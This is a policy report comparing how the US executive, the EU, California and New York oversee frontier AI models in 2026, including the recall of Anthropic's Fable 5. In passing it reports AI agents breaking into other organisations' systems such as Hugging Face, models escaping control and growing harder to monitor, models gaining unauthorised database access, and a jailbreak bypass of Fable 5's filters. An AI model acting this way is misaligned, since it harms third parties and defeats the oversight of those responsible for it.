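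The British government was also preparing in October to push for tougher security measures and call for international regulation, according to Telegraph reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The dispute over Mythos 5.1 makes an international approach easier to defend, because Britain needs American cooperation to test American models. Until other countries agree to such rules, AISI can test only the models that companies and the US government allow it to see.

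## The White House reviews of 2026

No American law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. In June 2026 the executive branch nevertheless used export controls to force one company's frontier model off the market. No administration had applied export controls to an AI model in this way before. The executive branch also asked a second company to hold back another model, and the company kept it from the public for almost two weeks.

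### From the Mythos alarm to an executive order

The Trump administration spent its first year removing rules on AI. Its attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials from the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the security agencies and two White House offices worked with the company on a new policy from around 21 April to 30 June. When CAISI signed testing agreements with three more companies in May, Axios called it a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

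Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after a postponement in May (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Most of the order concerns defending government computers and critical infrastructure against hackers, but Section 3 deals with new AI models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

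Under section 3, officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. Those partners could use it to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have a similar model.

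The order counts the 30 days back from the day the company plans to give the model to partners other than the government, although news reports often described them as a period before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days' access would still be within the terms. The arrangement does little about internal deployment, because the 30 days never apply to a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Since the benchmark measures only hacking, a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

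Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Christopher Koopman, head of a think tank called the Abundance Institute, objected that one part of the scheme is still compulsory. A company can decline to hand over a model, but it can't refuse the "covered" label or contest the secret test behind it, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that an intelligence agency makes the decision, not a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, but it is poorly placed to explain its decisions because it works in secret.

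### The recall of Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong filters, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few partners working on defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had joined Anthropic's staff in the preceding weeks in trying to break the filters. They spent thousands of hours in total, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

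On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

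This was a recall, the strongest of the stop powers, and a clear exception to Rosenbacke and colleagues' judgement that nobody outside the companies could stop anything. Because the ban covered foreign employees, it is also a rare case of an outsider restricting internal deployment.

The government's reason, which Lutnick gave in writing, was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. He did not explain what they would use the models for or present evidence that they were likely to get them.

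Anthropic had to work out the details itself, because it said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a problem. The trigger turned out to be a report from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, who had found a way round some of Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify flaws in software. On 12 June Anthropic described the results as a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then the company had given the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

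Anthropic also objected to the standard the recall implied. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled a model for one narrow bypass would have to halt nearly every new release.

Anthropic chose the comparison models and ran the tests while its flagship product was off the market, which is reason for some caution about its account. The security expert Alex Stamos, who also opposed the ban, told Tech Policy Press that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but was not the "unbeatable cyber God" people imagined. He said Anthropic had partly brought the trouble on itself by promoting the model so heavily.

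The comparison with weaker models shows only that this particular bypass yielded little. A broader bypass would have exposed much more in Fable 5 than in Haiku, because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Officials who had just learned of one gap in the filters could not immediately know how many others there were.

Anthropic's technical staff were meeting Commerce officials in Washington by Monday 15 June. Three days later, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked what technical tests the department had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to stop. They also asked who would decide when access could resume, and on what criteria.

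On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

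Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's researchers thought highly of the old safeguards, even though another part of the same department had recalled the model because of a weakness in them.

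### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls limit what American companies may send abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two provisions he cited. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

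Neither provision fits the case well. Customers send questions to Fable 5 and receive answers, but the model stays on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department had none. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

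The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains a further difficulty with the ban on access by foreigners inside the United States. The regulations treat giving technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export only if the technology is "released", and in 2016 the department stated that potential access was not enough. The department would most likely reply that users can "distil" a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, so access gives away the technology itself. The essay disputes this because engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, and the rules do not count handing over that version as a release.

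On 23 June a customer called Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court to set the order aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, leaving the court much less to decide.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had planned to launch it openly. The company said it was limiting the launch at the government's request, and Sam Altman called the change "bad news". TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that the request followed concerns in the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy.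 The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments could use the model.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The model became generally available the next day, thirteen days after the preview began.

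A White House official rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions on timing and scope rested entirely with the companies. The two accounts could both be true, since OpenAI may well have waited for a signal from the government even though the law did not require it to.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. Two days later an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies went to Washington to review the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration planned to show the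 text only to companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, advisers told the companies that for now the government would not test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The National Cyber Director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary led the work together, with no single official in charge. Five Democratic senators had written beforehand to ask what standards the government was using.

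It is reasonable to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the tests might teach attackers something. But these reasons don't explain why the government also has to hide the procedure, such as how long a review lasts and how a company can object to its result. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies have read the rules. Smaller developers have to guess what they will face.

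In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord, and on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not determine from the public record, including which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute had just lost early access to American models.

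### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the administration now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who may use them early and when companies may release them. He thinks the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Writers at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, have made a similar argument.

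For eighteen days, the Fable 5 order required a government licence, which made it licensing in the strict sense, although it bound only one company and applied only to foreigners. The GPT-5.6 preview was not licensing in this sense, because no rule prevented OpenAI from going ahead.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Later models under the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Export control order | Request | Voluntary arrangement |
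| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before general release | Before the company gives the model to partners |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days | Up to 30 days' access |
| How it ended | Commerce lifted the order on conditions | OpenAI launched after more tests | The company decides, according to the White House |
| Stated penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None | None in the order |

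The White House relies on the order's disclaimer. According to Axios, the official who denied giving OpenAI permission said the order bars compulsory licensing. But the disclaimer establishes only that section 3 does not authorise a licensing requirement, and section 5 preserves the powers that departments already hold under other laws. Lutnick could therefore demand a licence ten days after Trump signed the order without contradicting its text. In his letter of 30 June, he reminded Anthropic that he could do so again.

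Conner's case depends on the bottom row of the table. He argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier and could guess what might happen if it refused. Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, makes this more plausible. But the evidence comes from two companies in one month. OpenAI had been briefing officials before the Fable 5 order and may have agreed partly to keep their goodwill. No company is known to have refused such a request, so nobody knows whether the government would accept a refusal.

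The executive in effect has an informal veto over models that are good at hacking and run on a company's own servers. This is weaker than licensing, because a company can release its model if it hears no objection. But it is less predictable, since a licensing law would normally set out the criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Conner imagines a president who secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out under the present arrangements.

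### Judging the intervention

The executive branch acted quickly. It stopped a model three days after release, then reviewed new safeguards and lifted the order within another 18 days. No university committee or testing institute has the power to stop a model. But acting so quickly also did harm, because every customer lost Fable 5 without warning, including defenders who were using it to find flaws in their own systems. Calling Anthropic might have got the bypass fixed sooner than the order did.

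The government had experts, but it is unclear whether they shaped the decision. CAISI's documented involvement was in testing new safeguards after the recall. Lutnick mentioned no technical evaluation in his letter, and the House members had to ask whether one existed. If CAISI had first checked the Amazon report against other models, it could have learned within days what Anthropic later found. CAISI's small budget is a poor excuse for not doing so, because the comparison involved a handful of known flaws.

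The intervention looks weakest on equal treatment. Anthropic says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, yet both stayed on the market. If the fear was that Chinese military intelligence would use this ability, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to prevent it. Conner also notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and suspects that the administration was punishing an opponent. The milder treatment of OpenAI fits that suspicion, but it also has an innocent explanation, since GPT-5.6 was not yet public and a request was enough to delay it.

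Officials gave little justification throughout the reviews. Lutnick said there was a danger but did not support the claim, and neither Anthropic nor its customers could find out what would have satisfied him until he lifted the order. OpenAI's customers learned even less about why they had to wait.

These decisions are difficult to challenge in court. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the main statute on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A request like the one to OpenAI is even harder to challenge, because the company formally made the decision itself. A company that will need the government's goodwill for its next model also has good reason not to sue. Anthropic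 complied and negotiated, while a customer went to court.

### Why the executive might need this power

If the Amazon researchers had found a universal jailbreak and instructions for it had been spreading online, anyone with an account could have used one of the best hacking tools in existence. Congress would have needed at least weeks to pass a law. A court acts only when somebody brings a case, and CAISI can only advise. Anthropic could have withdrawn the model, but a company may be slow to accept that its main product is dangerous. An order within hours, issued before the evidence was complete, would have been the right response. Mayer Brown partly defends Commerce along these lines in its analysis, saying that the department used the tools it had against what it saw as a serious threat and that nothing prevents it from writing better-tailored rules later.

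The administration's critics accept much of this and object mostly to the procedure. Conner writes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Urgency justifies the first few days much better than the following two weeks. By 19 June officials had met Anthropic's engineers and could have written down what worried them and what would resolve it. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision. If such a power lapsed after fourteen days unless a judge had seen the evidence, Lutnick could still have sent his letter on 12 June, but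 he would have had to justify it by 26 June, the day he began to relax the order anyway.

A dedicated power would also suit the purpose better than export law. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian security engineer at a hospital could not. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

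## Regulators in the European Union, California and New York

Anthropic had no published rule to consult when Howard Lutnick took Fable 5 off the market. The European Union, California and New York have published their rules in advance. A company must assess the risks, write a plan for controlling them, follow that plan and report serious incidents. It doesn't need permission to release a model, but a regulator can penalise it afterwards if it fails to meet these requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

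### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest requirements for these models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can classify other models as posing it too. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) reported that companies with such models must evaluate them, test them as an attacker would, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

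A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies decide in advance how much computing to use for training, so the developers of Alder, the imaginary model from earlier sections, would probably have to notify the Commission before or during training. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, would then know about Alder months before its release.

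The Act describes the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign, but the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

Under the Code, a company first writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and sets out which are unacceptable. It has four weeks from its notification to confirm the framework and five more working days to send it to the AI Office. It must assess each model for four kinds of danger: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria. It must send the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release,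 with the test results and its reasons for going ahead. It normally has to involve independent evaluators too.

The Code gives a company two days to report an incident if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

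These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal or recall. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explained. Officials may also interview a company's staff, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026).

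An amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 but left this scheme in place. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. While governments were negotiating the amendment, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay did not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, a concession that predates the amendment.

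The Commission prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these fail. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission can get technical access to a model, appoint outside experts to test it and run proceedings that may lead to a fine. The company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These rights, which Anthropic did not have when it lost Fable 5, make a decision within three days much less likely.

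The Office has more specialists than most regulators but fewer than it probably needs. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe. In July, Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission then announced 38 additional staff to monitor companies, according to McNeil. It isn't clear how far these groups overlap. The Office would have about 80 people on this work if the evaluation unit is part of the safety unit, and about 115 if all three groups are separate. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff but no power to give orders. Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising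 general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission set up a scientific panel of 60 outside experts to support the Office. Members serve renewable two-year terms and may not work for a company that supplies these models, according to Agence Europe. If the panel suspects a concrete danger, it can issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. An alert allows the Commission to demand information, test the model or require changes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A third of the members can also authorise a request for information.

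The alert is unusual because it lets people who work for neither the company nor the regulator force the regulator to make a decision. But the experts cannot examine a model without the Commission's help, so an alert will usually depend on what companies and journalists have already revealed. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped control and the growing difficulty of monitoring them.

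### The first months of enforcement

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then. More than 30 companies received questions, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

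OpenAI and Anthropic received further requests in October about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office considered the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

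On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By then, almost five months had passed since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days after the first questions went out.

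The Commission may also lack the authority to punish what happened. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this puts the incidents outside the Act's scope. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument seems stronger for a model that the company later sold than for one that never leaves the company, since the Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this phrase refers to planned trials, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to reach Hugging Face.

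If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers do not apply to the stage at which the worst known loss of control occurred.

### California's SB 53

California's law grew out of a failed attempt to pass a stricter one. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor, vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts Newsom had appointed, then recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

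The law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they measure and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies can change their framework at any time, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

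When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can leave out details to protect trade secrets or public safety. The law is also one of the few that require companies to report on internal deployment. They must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months.

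The summaries and incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. SB 53 does not give that office the right to test models or require it to have a minimum number of technical staff. Only the attorney general can sue a company for violating SB 53. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise key definitions, but the final version only lets the state's technology department recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025).

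The attack on Hugging Face exposed a large gap in the reporting rules, because SB 53 did not cover it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents hurt nobody. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called the outcome a mistake.

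Newsom responded in September 2026 by ordering state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Separately, the legislature has passed SB 813, the bill on certifying private verifiers.

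### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to change it. The final version, signed in March 2026, drops the ban and closely follows California's law, as the law firm Cooley explained in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

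The most important difference is the regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will receive companies' reports. The department can also write further rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could therefore specify what a framework must contain without waiting for the legislature. The department has long experience supervising companies that are reluctant to disclose information, but it will need to recruit people who understand frontier models, and the law does not specify how many.

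| | European Union | California | New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Any supplier of such a model | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Where the framework goes | To the AI Office | To the public | To the public |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
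| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Stop power | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | None |

### SB 53 after a year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out its law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, reports that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed have become documented concerns. Models have found and exploited unknown flaws in software and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

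They argue that governments that regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. They defend SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems by producing evidence for later rules, while companies choose their own methods and the state checks their claims. On this view, the law's modest demands are partly deliberate.

But the researchers find that the checking is underdeveloped. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. California still has to settle basic questions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention first. The study gives more advice on implementation than evidence that SB 53 has made any model safer, which would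 be hard to show when the law has been in force for less than a year.

The list of contributors also shows that the same small pool of experts writes the rules, applies them and works for the companies that must obey them. Since working on the study, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which the study advises. Another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The study discloses these moves.

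### A dangerous finding a week before release

Suppose Alder's developer plans to release it on Monday 8 March 2027. On 1 March, testers discover that Alder can guide someone with basic training through making a dangerous virus, and that a simple trick bypasses its refusals. Nobody has been harmed. The company is large enough for all three laws to apply, and it has signed the EU's Code.

In Europe, the company must revise its risk assessment and compare the result with its own framework. If the risk is unacceptable by that standard, it must add safeguards or hold Alder back. The company should send the AI Office its report on the model by 8 March, although a company acting in good faith may send an interim version first and complete it within 15 working days. There is no fixed deadline for telling the Office about the finding any earlier.

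The Office could still hear about it from an employee through its confidential whistleblower channel. It could then demand documents and access to Alder. It might not be able to forbid the release, because the Act's powers mostly concern models already on the market. Once Alder was on sale, the Office could clearly restrict or recall it.

In California, the company must follow its published framework and, by 8 March, publish a summary of its risk assessment, though it can withhold the details of the virus. It doesn't have to file an incident report, because testers found the ability before anyone used it. If the company had been using Alder internally, the finding might appear in its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services, perhaps weeks later. SB 53 gives no official the power to delay the release. If the framework rules out releasing such a model and the company releases it anyway,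 the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

New York would require much the same, with reports going to the Department of Financial Services. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would not apply, because none has occurred. Unless the department has written stricter rules by then, it could only seek a penalty afterwards.

In both states, the company's obligations depend largely on how it worded its framework. If it promised not to release a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon, it has to keep that promise. But if it wrote only that it "may consider" a delay, it can release Alder without breaking its promise, as long as it describes the risk honestly.

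### Whether companies should set their own limits

The main advantage of this approach is speed. A company that finds no serious problem can release its model at once, without waiting for an official who may know less about it than the company's own engineers do. A company can also adopt better tests as the science advances, without waiting for a legislature, which matters because several important tests are only a year or two old.

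Holding a company to its own plan gives it a reason to promise less. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored poorly, and under SB 53 a company can lower its standards by publishing a new version with an explanation. Even Anthropic, the highest scorer, withdrew its commitment to pause training. Publication discourages such changes somewhat, because journalists, customers and employees can compare the old promise with the new one, but this has the least effect when competitors are making the same change.

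This objection applies less to European law than to American law. The duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act itself, so the Commission can find a company's framework inadequate even if the company has followed it fully. New York's regulator may be able to set a similar minimum through its rules, but California's cannot, at least until the governor's proposed standards become law.

A regulator without testers also has to trust the companies' documents, as the federal department did when it registered a mailbox as an ethics board. In November, three research and campaign groups made the same complaint about the EU in an open letter supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others. According to Uuk's summary, the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations, and the groups want the EU to build the capacity to check them, for example on computing use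 and test results.

Defenders of the model reply that lying is risky for companies. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. An employee who knows that a test result is false can tell the attorney general, who can then demand records. This makes outright fraud less likely, especially at companies whose staff already worry about safety.

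It does little about honest mistakes. Anthropic's reviewers sincerely recommended giving staff access to an early Mythos model without having noticed its most concerning behaviour. A summary written that day would have been honest but wrong, and a whistleblower would have had nothing to reveal. Only someone who tested the model again, for longer or in a different way, could have corrected the mistake. The AI Office has the legal power to run such tests, but its known actions up to early December were dialogues and written questions.

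The size of the penalties matters too. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum for a single violation would be $1 million, or about ten minutes of the company's revenue. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit by the state would damage the company's reputation. But a manager who expected to lose customers by delaying Alder for a month would readily accept the California fine.

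## Drug and aircraft approval as models for AI

American law requires some companies to get permission before they sell a product that could kill people. Drug makers need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each new drug, and aircraft makers need certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new design. People who want licensing for frontier AI often cite these agencies as models.

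The two agencies get their expertise in different ways. The FDA employs its own scientists to review companies' evidence and pays for much of the review with fees from those companies. The FAA leaves much of the checking to the manufacturers' own engineers.

### How the FDA approves a drug

A company can create a compound and test it on cells and animals without the FDA's approval. Before giving it to people, the company must submit its results and a plan for the first trial, and the FDA then has 30 days to object. Trials normally have three phases, the first with a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, the second with perhaps a few hundred patients, and the third with several hundred to several thousand. In the third phase, researchers usually compare the drug with a placebo or existing treatment, assigning patients at random. The FDA can halt the trials at any point.

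A drug company has to show that its drug is safe for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that it works. Before 1962, an application took effect automatically, normally after 60 days, unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence for thalidomide inadequate and kept it off the American market, while elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Congress then changed the law to require the FDA's explicit approval. The White House's informal arrangement for AI models resembles the older rule, since a company can go ahead if officials don't object.

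The FDA aims to decide 90 percent of standard drug applications within ten months. Its target is six months for priority applications, which are for drugs that may be a major improvement on existing treatment. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods start after a 60-day initial check. The FDA first adopted such targets under a 1992 law that also introduced industry fees, and its goal for standard applications was then twelve months. In the 2027 financial year, a company pays $4,600,753 for an application that includes clinical data, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The FDA expects prescription drug fees to bring in more than $1.5 billion.

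A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or refuses its drug, and it can't take the application to a more lenient agency. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current law runs to September 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. Although no single company can buy a decision this way, the industry as a whole influences how fast the agency works.

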